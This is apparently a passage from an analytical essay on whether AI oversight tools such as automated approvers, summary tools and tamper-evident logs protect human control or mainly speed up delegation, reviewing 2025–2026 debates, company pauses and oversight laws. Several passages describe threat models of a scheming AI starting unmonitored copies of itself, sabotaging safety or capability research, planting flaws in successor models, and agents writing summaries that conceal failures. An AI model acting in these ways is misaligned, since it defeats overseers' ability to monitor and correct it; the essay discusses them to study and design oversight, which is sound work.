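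Even that saving must be weighed against the time and money spent building the safeguards. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The incidents and the response to them therefore slowed the company down overall, even if good tools shortened the delay. The tools would speed up work in a lasting way only if they kept saving time after the pauses ended.

Anthropic has published better evidence about delegation itself. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could easily have biased the results. But a rise that large is unlikely to be only measurement error.

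Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, which is compatible with Claude doing 26 percent of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74 percent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. If Claude needed half as long as people did, the speed-up would be only 1.15 times. To double the pace, agents would have to do at least half the work, even if they did it instantly.

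The calculation assumes that the tasks are done one after another and that the amount of work stays the same. But agents might run extra experiments that no person would have had time for. This would raise Claude's share of the work without saving time, though the extra results might still speed up progress.

The effect of the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe depends mainly on how large a further gain each gain produces. In a hypothetical case, better agents speed up research by 10 percent, and the resulting improvements speed it up by another 3 percent, then 0.9 percent, and so on. These gains level off at a total of about 14 percent. The loop keeps accelerating only if each round adds more than the last. Anthropic's 26 percent figure measures how much work agents lead at one point in the loop, so it can't show whether the gains are growing or shrinking from round to round.

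It also doesn't show that cheaper oversight caused the rise. Anthropic rolled out auto mode over the same period, and its researchers may well have handed over longer jobs as a result, but its models also improved then. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to compare how quickly teams using the same model finished similar research with and without automated approval.

### What would have happened without the tools

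OpenAI's history can't show what the company would have done without its new safeguards. They sped up its work if it would otherwise have waited longer to resume, but only made the work safer if it would have resumed on the old schedule anyway. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because OpenAI ran powerful agents without its usual monitors in the July tests. However, carrying on as before would have been much harder after the break-in.

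The pauses are also a less direct test of cheaper oversight than they seem, because OpenAI spent more on oversight after August, with monitoring that added roughly a fifth to the computing cost of the work. The September pause ended after OpenAI repaired its security, improved its monitoring and cut off internet access, so monitoring alone doesn't explain the restart. The August pause fits premise 2 best because OpenAI required wider monitoring before restarting, though it also required stronger isolation.

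Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the company that made the decisions. It has more reason to describe a pause it handled well than a risky run it never stopped, and the July tests became public only because they ended in a break-in. Published accounts of pauses will therefore make companies look more responsive to missing safeguards than they usually are.

OpenAI probably has the records to answer the question for August, because it reviewed its research workloads one at a time. It could report when each one stopped, which safeguard it still needed and when that safeguard became available. If many workloads lacked only monitoring and restarted as soon as it was ready, the monitoring let them resume sooner. If most still needed isolation, or restarted before their monitoring was ready, cheaper oversight made little difference to when work resumed.

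## Arguments over whether oversight research speeds up AI

OpenAI's records might show whether better monitoring shortened one pause, but researchers have to decide which tools to build without seeing those records. Some people argue that alignment or oversight research can do more harm than good, because it makes AI easier to sell or prevents failures that would have made people more careful. Others fear that people will lose their say in important decisions if checking AI stays slow and expensive. Most of these arguments date from 2025 or earlier, so the pauses of 2026 partly test them.

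### Safety that customers pay for

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities sooner. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that can outperform people at virtually any intellectual task. His argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence would give its users enormous power, possibly including cheap ways to kill most of humanity.
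2. Training one system to refuse dangerous requests won't contain that power, because other people will build systems without such limits.
3. Alignment and control research makes superintelligence easier to develop commercially, so it arrives sooner.
4. The institutions that protect society from dangerous technologies will struggle to keep up.

Nielsen supports the first step with the history of physics. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. He supports the second step with work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

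The third step concerns oversight tools. Few customers will pay for an agent that deletes their files, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Nielsen therefore calls alignment "a form of market-supplied safety". He accepts that work on alignment or control reduces some risks, but he thinks society has far too little of the safety that no customer is asking for, such as stopping the spread of technologies that could end civilisation.

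The best reply is that companies won't necessarily pay for oversight of rare, severe failures either. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of a failure that would do $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would refuse to pay $100 million a year for a monitor that removed the risk, even though it would be worth about fifty times that to everyone else.

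If the company wouldn't buy this monitor, it presumably wasn't holding back any work because it lacked one. Giving it the monitor for free would then reduce the risk without speeding up its work. OpenAI's July 2026 tests fit this description, since it ran them without the monitors it already had.

If a company has promised not to proceed without a monitor, building one lets it go ahead. Many tools catch both ordinary and catastrophic failures. A program that blocks an agent from sabotaging a training run may also block it from deleting a customer's database, and customers will pay for that protection.

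Even for tools that companies want, outside researchers may not change the timing much. If a company would have built the same monitor six months later, an outsider's version brings its effects forward by at most six months. Nielsen gives no estimate of how much alignment work speeds up AI. The speed-up could be large if outsiders solve a problem the companies couldn't, but small if they only save the companies some engineering work.

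None of this addresses his first two steps. Monitoring one company's agents does nothing to stop a cult that has an unguarded model from elsewhere. That seems to me a good reason for more people to work on controlling dangerous technologies, but it doesn't show that monitoring is harmful.

### Failures that serve as warnings

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit objects to a narrower field called AI control. Control researchers design safeguards that should prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI system has goals of its own and is trying to get around them. Kulveit offers his argument as a guess about how things will go:

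1. Governments, companies and other institutions already resist takeover by any single agent, so they would usually stop a misaligned AI that escaped its developer.
2. The struggle would be a warning incident, a visible and survivable failure that leads institutions to respond.
3. If safeguards stop the AI inside the company, the company will play the event down and little will change.
4. Control therefore removes moderate failures while leaving the largest ones, which its safeguards can't stop.

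He compares control to a dam that holds back moderate floods but not the worst ones. People feel safe and build close to the river, so the next great flood destroys more houses. In an invented case, a moderate flood destroys 5 houses once every ten years and a great flood destroys 20 once every fifty, an average of 0.9 houses a year. A dam that stops only the moderate floods cuts the average to 0.4. It does more harm than good only if people build so much that a great flood destroys more than 45 houses. That is 2.25 times the original 20, so the break-even volume is 2.25.

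The dam illustrates risk compensation, but Kulveit's main concern is the loss of warnings. How much that loss matters depends on how often warnings lead to a serious response. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if nothing changes and 10 percent if institutions respond seriously. Without control, a moderate public failure has a 50 percent chance of happening, and half of such failures lead to a serious response. The overall risk is then 17.5 percent. If control prevents all these failures and nobody responds to the attempts it catches, it has to prevent at least one in eight catastrophes directly to make up for the lost warnings. If a fifth of the caught attempts lead to a serious response, it has to prevent only about one in thirteen.

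A control researcher replied under the post that looking for misbehaviour should produce more evidence of danger than not looking. The researcher also doubted that a capable AI would cause the kind of public trouble Kulveit has in mind, because an AI seeking power would do better to start an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, sabotage research, or plant hidden flaws in later models. Outsiders would never see these things, so only the company could catch them. The researcher thought that only an escape might provoke a much stronger response if it succeeded than if the company caught the attempt.

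Kulveit answered that it matters who has the evidence, because a company's safety team may learn of a failure without the public hearing of it. He pointed to aviation, where governments acted on known hazards only after people had died. He also cited Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot whose strange behaviour alarmed people outside the industry. He thinks proper safeguards would have kept that behaviour out of public view. The control researcher did not think Sydney had changed society's response much.

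Another commenter objected that it would be wrong to knowingly allow a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit said he was not asking anyone to create warnings deliberately. But a researcher who declines to build a safeguard for this reason still accepts harm to people who had no say, in return for a political response that may never happen.

In the same discussion, Kulveit asked whether any company would shut down if it caught its new model sabotaging its work or running unmonitored. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a partial answer. It began when the company's own monitor flagged a training run, and OpenAI disclosed the incident. This was a stronger response than Kulveit expected to a failure caught inside a company, but it was far from a shutdown.

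But the monitor was covering that run because of the Hugging Face break-in in July, which did harm an outside company. A visible failure led to better monitoring, which then produced a further warning with much less harm. This supports both sides and suggests that public failures and internal detection can complement each other.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't save her, so it will only make her fall worse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

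1. A safety failure is certain to occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Cappelen and colleagues defend the first mainly by arguing that safety depends on people and devices that make mistakes. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helps with safety as fast as it becomes more dangerous, they argue, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be disastrous.

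Whether a failure is inevitable depends on how the yearly risk changes. The table compares a risk that stays at 1 percent with one that starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a twentieth each year.

| Yearly risk of failure | Within 3 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 3% | 63% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year | 3% | 18% | 18% |

Failure is certain in the long run if the risk stays constant, but it probably never happens if the risk keeps shrinking this fast. Cappelen and colleagues would say that human error keeps the risk from falling below some minimum. That is plausible while people keep building more powerful systems, but they might stop. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes two ways this could happen. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the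 research.

The timescale also matters. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain that they are considering a failure of alignment over thousands of years. Even if failure is nearly certain over that period, we can infer little from it about a monitor that will be obsolete in three years. At three years, the risk in both rows of the table is still about 3 percent.

The second premise has a more serious problem, because it judges the state of the world by the first failure alone. If a monitor halves each year's risk of failure and changes nothing else, the first failure will probably come later and do more damage. But the monitor also halves the expected damage in each year, and therefore the expected total over any period.

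Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. They agree that we should obviously save it, even though the first attack would then be much bigger. But they say AI may be different, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. Apparent safety might also attract funding and bring the final catastrophe closer.

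Kulveit and Nielsen make these arguments, and the climber argument works only if at least one of them holds. It does show that even a small effect could be decisive. If destroying the village lowered the chance of both later attacks by half a percentage point, it would save slightly more lives than it took. Nobody can estimate the political effects of a disaster that precisely, and a panicked response could just as easily raise the danger by half a point.

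Chalk may also be a poor comparison for oversight. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber can grab one as she falls. A monitor that stops an agent partway through a harmful action works like a handle, if the agent isn't yet powerful enough to disable it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that some people's main safety proposal is to halt AI development, which would be like asking the climber to come down.

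### Getting research out of AI that nobody trusts

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) thinks the main danger comes from superintelligence, not from the weaker systems that control researchers study. He expects companies to ask those weaker systems how to make superintelligence safe, receive answers that look good but are wrong, and then build it. If control makes an untrustworthy AI seem fit for this work, a company could build superintelligence sooner.

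A commenter on his post argued that if control lets companies get useful research out of AI, they will use it to build superintelligence at least as eagerly as to make it safe, so safety research might speed up and still finish too late.

Someone on the control side replied that this objection may be right but applies to anything that gives AI developers more options. They thought methods offering more safety for a given loss of usefulness were generally a good bet. Another commenter added that getting honest work out of a scheming AI, one that pursues hidden goals while pretending to cooperate, speeds up capability research only if the AI would otherwise have sabotaged that research.

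Sabotage of capability research may be less common than sabotage of safety research, since it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. In a hypothetical example, building superintelligence would take nine years at full speed, and making it safe would take eight. Sabotage slows capability research to 90 percent of full speed and safety research to 40 percent, and control raises these to 95 and 80 percent.

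| | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Years until superintelligence | 10 | 9.5 |
| Years until researchers can make it safe | 20 | 10 |
| Gap | 10 years | 6 months |

Control brings superintelligence forward by six months, which is a real drawback. It also means that safety research finishes six months after superintelligence arrives instead of ten years after. That is still too late, but a six-month pause would close the gap, whereas without control the pause would have to last ten years. The commenter who raised the objection wanted control researchers to make a pause part of their strategy. The researchers replied that control is only one research direction and that they had never presented it as a complete plan.

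The result reverses if an AI has more reason to sabotage capability research than safety research, perhaps to avoid being replaced by a more powerful successor. The commenters disagreed about which kind of research an AI would be more likely to sabotage. If the AI isn't scheming, control has no sabotage to prevent, and the comparison depends on whether the tools save more time for safety researchers or for everyone else.

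### Keeping people in decisions they would otherwise lose

The case for cheap oversight starts from gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control mentioned earlier. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument with four steps, none of which requires an AI to seize power:

1. People have influence over the economy, the state and culture partly because those systems need them.
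2. AI will offer more competitive replacements for people in most roles.
3. Organisations that keep people in those roles will lose out to ones that don't.
4. Human influence will therefore shrink, perhaps permanently.

If this is right, lowering the cost of oversight makes it easier for an organisation to survive while keeping people involved. Suppose a firm spends $100 on a piece of work and sells it for $110. Human review that costs $15 would turn its $10 profit into a $5 loss. If a tool cut the cost of review to $5, the firm would make a $5 profit and could afford to keep its reviewers.

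The relief may not last. If AI later cuts the firm's other costs to $50 and competition pushes the price down to $55, a $5 review leaves no profit. The cost of human review has to keep falling along with the firm's other costs, but people can only read and think so fast.

Douglas's follow-up, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), proposes developing better ways to measure the loss of human influence, and AI that helps people govern society more capably. He expects rules that keep people in place to be "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He also wants developers to build AI that complements people, to extend the period in which a person working with AI does better than AI alone.

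This last proposal comes closest to a call for cheaper oversight, and it raises the same concern about speeding up AI. One commenter argued that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is usually to make it more generally capable, which also brings full automation closer. Another thought that most of the economic value of automation comes from removing people entirely, so companies would have little interest in partial automation. Douglas answered that many developers aim for fully autonomous agents because they are an obvious target, and that better alternatives could draw some investment away.

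A deeper objection to using cheap oversight as the remedy is that it may keep a person present without giving her any influence. For example, once an AI recommends decisions and summarises the reasons, a department might raise a benefits officer's daily load from 48 cases, at ten minutes each, to 480, at one minute each. She would still sign every decision, but if she had no time to look beyond the summary, the AI would in effect be making them. As Green found with government algorithms, her signature could also make it easier for the department to defend the system.

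She also used to have influence because the department couldn't work without her. Once it can, she stays only because a law or a manager requires it. A tool that makes her faster doesn't restore that bargaining power. It could still help if it let her spend ten minutes on each of the 48 cases that mattered most, but the department would have to choose to use it that way.

Some critics doubt the disempowerment argument itself. People might give up day-to-day decisions and still control the outcome through property rights, much as shareholders own companies they don't run. Douglas expects such rights won't hold by default, though he thinks this needs more study. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The pauses of 2026 interrupted that progress for only a few weeks.

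Kulveit wants people to keep real influence over society, and he doubts that safeguards inside AI companies will preserve it. These positions are compatible, and neither commits him to supporting faster approval of an agent's actions.

### Two disagreements about facts

Much of the dispute depends on how much AI companies would slow down without these tools, and whether visible failures lead to lasting restraint.

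| | Visible failures lead to lasting restraint | Visible failures are soon forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would slow down a lot without the tools | Nielsen and Kulveit both have a strong case | Nielsen has a strong case if society uses the extra time well |
| Companies would hardly slow down | Kulveit has a case, unless caught attempts also lead to restraint | Cheap oversight adds protection at little cost |

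The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether companies hold back work until they have better safeguards. OpenAI did so with some work, while Anthropic dropped its pledge to do so. The answer probably differs between companies and changes within a company after a serious incident.

The second question is harder because a lasting response doesn't necessarily restrain AI. In Kulveit's example of aviation, accidents led to public regulation that bound every company, which is encouraging, but the regulation made flying safer without stopping its growth. One commenter on his post expects society to respond to AI only once large numbers of people lose their jobs, which might be too late to affect the risk of takeover.

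Wider monitoring is the part of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in that has lasted so far. The company could expand its monitoring only because its existing monitors worked well enough to extend.

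## How to judge whether an oversight tool protects human control

People who build or fund oversight tools have to make decisions before these disputes are settled. To do so, they need to estimate each tool's differential protection, which is how much it increases effective human control after accounting for the delegation and capability growth it causes. Researchers have proposed several ways to tell protective technology from technology that mainly speeds things up. But these criteria apply to the technology itself, and an oversight tool's effect depends heavily on who uses it.

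### Existing criteria

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that we probably cannot stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but that we can influence which technologies come first. He called for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, vaccines should be developed before new biological weapons.

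Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted this idea for research funders and regulators. They favour defences, safety features and low-risk substitutes. Their approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps these conditions.

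By this standard, a program that approves agents' actions looks like a safety technology, but predicting its effect requires knowing who will use it. It protects a company that had stopped checking its agents, but for a careful company it may mostly make delegation easier. Judging a tool together with the rules for its use would help. Sandbrink and colleagues were open to a similar approach. In a forum post about their paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they saw merit in a definition of technology that includes methods and the design of institutions.

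In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to measure how much a method improves safety and how much it makes AI more capable in general. They call the gain in general capability a capabilities externality. A better detector of unusual inputs does well on this test if it leaves the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged.

Most agent monitors would do well too, because they don't make any model smarter. OpenAI's monitors didn't either, yet the company restarted training after expanding them. The side effect on capability came from the company's decision, which an accuracy test can't detect. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the worry that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort, and that the field should be on guard in future. That was a fair answer in 2022,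 but the leading companies now do a lot of monitoring. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend making safety features less costly so that future developers will include more of them, which assumes that developers won't use the saving to go faster.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a single score for each model, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score. The correlation was 78 percent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 89 percent for QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Researchers had used both to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on work that people can't fully judge. The capability tests correlated with each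 other at only 68 percent on average, so the two oversight benchmarks were in effect capability tests too.

These benchmarks measure whether a model answers correctly, which is weak evidence of whether a person can supervise it. Newer tests come closer to measuring supervision. Ji and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, for example, measured what agents did with an automated check in place. Wang, Low and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, so scores on a test of such monitoring would tend to fall as models became more capable. But even a perfect test of oversight would not measure what people do once they have the tool, such as running twice as many agents. Five further questions, about the tool and its deployer together, cover most of what is missing.

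### What oversight would exist without the tool?

Suppose an automated check reviews 1,000 agent actions a day for each team at a company. Ten of those actions are dangerous, and the check misses one. The company then switches the check off for a random half of the teams for a month. Some of these teams cut back to 300 actions a day, three of them dangerous, and read them all. They miss 30 percent of the dangerous ones, so an average of 0.9 get through each day. Other teams let all 1,000 actions run unread, and all ten dangerous ones get through.

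The check more than triples delegation by the careful teams, while harm stays about the same. It prevents nine-tenths of the harm from the careless teams without increasing how much they delegate. An average across all teams would hide this difference, so the company should report the results separately for high-stakes and low-stakes work.

A trial that removes the check has two drawbacks. Teams that have relied on it for a year may have lost the habit of reading the work themselves, and so do worse than if they had never had the check. The company also shouldn't remove a safeguard from work that could damage customers' data. Introducing a new tool to some teams before others avoids both problems, because the company can record how people work before they get the tool instead of taking it away later.

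### Does activity grow past the break-even volume?

The break-even volumes for Anthropic's auto mode ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, depending on what it replaced. To find out whether it has passed its break-even volume, a deployer needs to count its agents' actions and weight them by the damage they could do. It also needs a comparison group without the tool, because agent use is growing with or without it.

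Human control has a similar threshold. If a tool lets a person properly examine k times as many decisions as before, her share of the decisions falls once their number grows by more than a factor of k. In the opening example, k was 1.5 and total harm broke even at 4 times the original volume, so growth by a factor between 1.5 and 4 would have reduced both total harm and the developer's share of the decisions.

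Companies already count actions, but k is harder to measure. A company could pick some of an agent's decisions at random while people can still reverse them, ask the person responsible to explain each one, and see whether she can change those she disagrees with. If she can explain 12 out of 20 before the company adopts the tool and 5 out of 20 afterwards, she has lost control, even if there were few accidents.

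### Who can stop the agent?

Passi and Singh distinguish between delegating an action and delegating discretion, the judgement about how to do a task. A program that screens each action for danger can block a deletion, but it usually doesn't assess whether the agent chose a sensible method. If no person can stop the agent, nobody is supervising how it uses that discretion.

Programs should be able to stop agents, since people can be slow to act, as OpenAI's staff were in September 2026. It would probably be best to let either a program or a person stop a run, but let only a person restart it. That person would need enough information to judge whether restarting was safe.

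To test human control, a deployer can plant a harmless but clearly unauthorised action in a long run, then check whether a person hears about it, how long she takes to respond and whether the stop works. Records of past stops are useful too, especially if they show how often managers overruled the person who stopped a run. Someone who expects trouble for delaying a project has less power to stop it, even if she has a stop button. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people who also get the time, training, authority and expertise for it.

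### Is the deployer holding work back?

In the game models, safety gains could backfire mainly when a developer had been holding back. Before introducing a monitor, a company can check whether it is holding back by listing the agent projects it has postponed and the reason for each. If it has postponed 50, with 20 waiting for computer chips, 15 for staff, 10 for better models and 5 for adequate monitoring, the monitor would allow at most five to go ahead. That might still matter a great deal if one of the five is the company's largest training run.

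The released projects also need chips and staff. If every chip is already in use, these projects will replace other work, and the company's total activity will stay the same. The work may become more dangerous, though, because projects that were waiting for monitoring are likely to be riskier than the ones they replace.

The company should write the list in advance because people can misremember why they postponed something. Outsiders should also see the list, since a company seeking approval for a monitor has a reason to say that nothing was waiting for that monitor. The answer may change within one company, as it did at OpenAI between July and August 2026.

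Unfortunately, the reckless deployers with whom a tool would do the most good are also the least likely to install it voluntarily.

### Does a rule fix a minimum of oversight?

Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes to examine a decision properly. If the company's agents make 100 consequential decisions a day, she can examine 40 percent of them. Then a tool halves the time she needs for each decision.

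| | Decisions per day | Examined by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 40% |
| With the tool, no minimum, four times the decisions | 400 | 20% |
| With the tool, minimum stays at 40% | up to 200 | at least 40% |
| With the tool, minimum rises to 80% | up to 100 | at least 80% |

With the same staff, the largest number of decisions the rule allows is:

review time ÷ (time per decision × minimum share)

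If the time per decision halves and the person's minimum share stays the same, the company can double its delegation. A fixed minimum protects that share but lets the company use all the saved time to delegate more. The company would have to raise the minimum as review gets faster to use all the saved time for control. Raising it to 60 percent in this example would split the saved time between delegation and control, allowing up to 133 decisions a day.

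The rule's wording matters, but so do who checks compliance and who can change the rule. A company may drop a voluntary minimum under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

### Three tools compared

The answers to these questions differ for an automated approver of agent actions, a program that summarises an agent's work for a human reviewer, and a tamper-evident log. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes an entry, the fingerprints from that point on stop matching. An outside auditor who regularly receives the latest fingerprint can detect the change.

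| | Automated approver | Summary tool | Log open to outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight without the tool | None for many users, careful reading for some | Slower reading, or skimming | Records the company can edit or withhold |
| Growth past break-even | Possible, because agents can run unattended | Less likely, because a person still has to read | Unlikely, because the log saves the user little time |
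| Power to stop | Mostly a program | A person | Nobody during the run, unless someone adds a monitor |
| Deployer holding back | Speeds up users who were waiting for approvals | Speeds up teams that were short of reviewers | Speeds up deployers whose customers or regulators demand records |
| Minimum of oversight | Needs a rule on which decisions go to a person | Works well with a rule on how much people review | Works well with a duty to undergo audits |
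| Likely result | Less harm, but often less human say | More human say if the workload stays manageable | More accountability, but little control during a run |

The approver has the widest range of possible results. Its effect depends on how many dangerous actions come from users who used to review actions carefully, and on which decisions it sends to a person. Neither fact is public for any major product. An approver that stopped dangerous actions and sent important design choices to a person could limit harm and preserve human control, but it would save users less time.

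The summary tool looks better because a person still makes the decision. In that respect it resembles the fast messaging that gives managers more say in their workers' decisions. But Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures, so an agent's summary of its own work could hide what the reviewer needs to see. Another weakness is that the reviewer's manager may give her more to read.

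Suppose an agent makes 60 changes a day. Without summaries, the reviewer has time to check only 20 and catches 70 percent of the bad changes in that group, or 23 percent of all bad changes. With summaries, she gets through all 60. The summaries mention 80 percent of the bad changes and she catches 60 percent of those, so she catches 48 percent of all bad changes. If her manager then triples the workload to 180 changes, she still has time for only 60 and catches just 16 percent. The summaries roughly double her control if her workload stays the same, but she loses the whole gain once the workload slightly more than doubles. A company could measure her catch rates with and without summaries in an afternoon by planting bad changes, but it can't test in advance how managers will change workloads.

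The log is the least likely of the three to speed up delegation, though it still could, since on-board computers led trucking companies to put their own employees in charge of more long hauls. It gives people little control while the agent is working. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a harmful one. She would do better to trace what led to a known incident, or to use a program to search for suspicious actions.

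A tamper-evident log also can't reveal actions that were never recorded in it. METR and Redwood Research found a similar weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. But if auditors can confirm that the log is complete, people outside the company can use it to learn about failures that the company caught and kept quiet, which neither of the other tools allows. Such hidden failures were Jan Kulveit's main concern about safeguards inside AI companies.

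### Rules that put the saving into control

A review quota is the most direct way to set a minimum level of human review. A company could require people to examine a random 5 percent of the actions its automated check approves, plus every action whose potential damage exceeds a set level. The amount of review would then grow with the number of actions, so the company couldn't delegate more without paying for more of people's time.

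Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The audits apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. The law therefore covers agents doing AI research, which matters for premise 4.

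Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that the public will see redacted summaries of the audits, while the full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

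The law also doesn't set a minimum level of oversight. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the auditor reviews whether a company is complying with its own policies, so a company that promises little can pass easily. This could discourage companies from making specific promises, such as human review of every high-stakes action, because they will have to show that they keep them. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, which is at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any company that must undergo the audits.

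Some critics think even this goes too far. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The complaint is reasonable, but a numerical minimum of oversight would partly address it, because an auditor can count reviews and measure catch rates more objectively than she can judge whether a safeguard is adequate. By contrast, Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab argues in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) that transparency, testing and auditing should be a foundation for accountability, with room for stricter requirements later.

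Congress could still change what states may require. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would preserve more protective state laws. The full text of that version was not yet public on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is unclear how the original wording would affect the Illinois audits, which are already law but haven't begun.

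At the federal level, companies have made only voluntary commitments. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the September 2026 White House accord as a nonbinding pledge. That month, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported.

Evaluators inside a laboratory could answer several of the five questions better than annual auditors. They could see which projects are waiting for a monitor, watch a stop drill, and check whether staff use the time saved to review more work or run more agents. But their presence doesn't set a minimum level of oversight. They also depend on the company for access, so it matters whether they can publish what they find and what happens if the company asks them to leave. An evaluator who learns that a safeguard has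 failed but can't tell anyone outside the company adds little to what the company's own safety team already does.

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and intervene, override it or disregard its recommendations. These requirements would make it hard for a deployer of a high-risk system to replace its human overseers entirely with an automated approver. But they wouldn't prevent the deployer from giving each overseer ten times as many cases, because they don't specify how many decisions a person must examine or how long she should have for each.

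The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties would mostly cover uses such as assessing people for jobs or benefits, so they could easily exclude an agent that writes ordinary software, or even one that helps train new AI models.

### Would such rules produce only signatures?

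Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when a pause button or approval prompt gives the appearance of supervision but people lack the conditions they need to act. Requiring a minimum of human review could easily produce nominal oversight. For example, a law requiring Anthropic's paid testers to approve every command wouldn't have made them read more carefully. Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

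Nominal review also costs money that could have paid for a better automated check. A typical tester would have raised auto mode's catch rate by less than one percentage point. If a human reviewer adds no more than that, a review quota wastes her time and gives the company a misleading defence when something goes wrong.

A rule for human oversight could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, rather than counting their approvals. Evaluators could measure that share by planting harmless mistakes in the work. Suppose reviewers catch 10 percent of planted mistakes when they spend one minute on each case and 60 percent when they spend ten. If the law requires 50 percent, a company that allows one minute per case would have to give reviewers more time, send them fewer cases or buy a tool that helps them find more mistakes. A summary tool would help the company comply only if it raised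 the catch rate, so the rule would reward tools that improve control but not ones that only speed up approvals.

Planted mistakes would also help keep reviewers alert. In the simplified version of Bastani and Cachon's model, planting enough of them to raise the share of work with errors from 1 to 10 percent would cut the bonus a reviewer needs by 90 percent.

Measuring the catch rate precisely requires many planted mistakes. With 50, a measured catch rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200, the margin is about 7. A large company could easily plant 200 in a month, but a small team might need a year. The company shouldn't write the mistakes itself, because it could make them easy to spot. Outside evaluators could base them on real incidents and keep changing them so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

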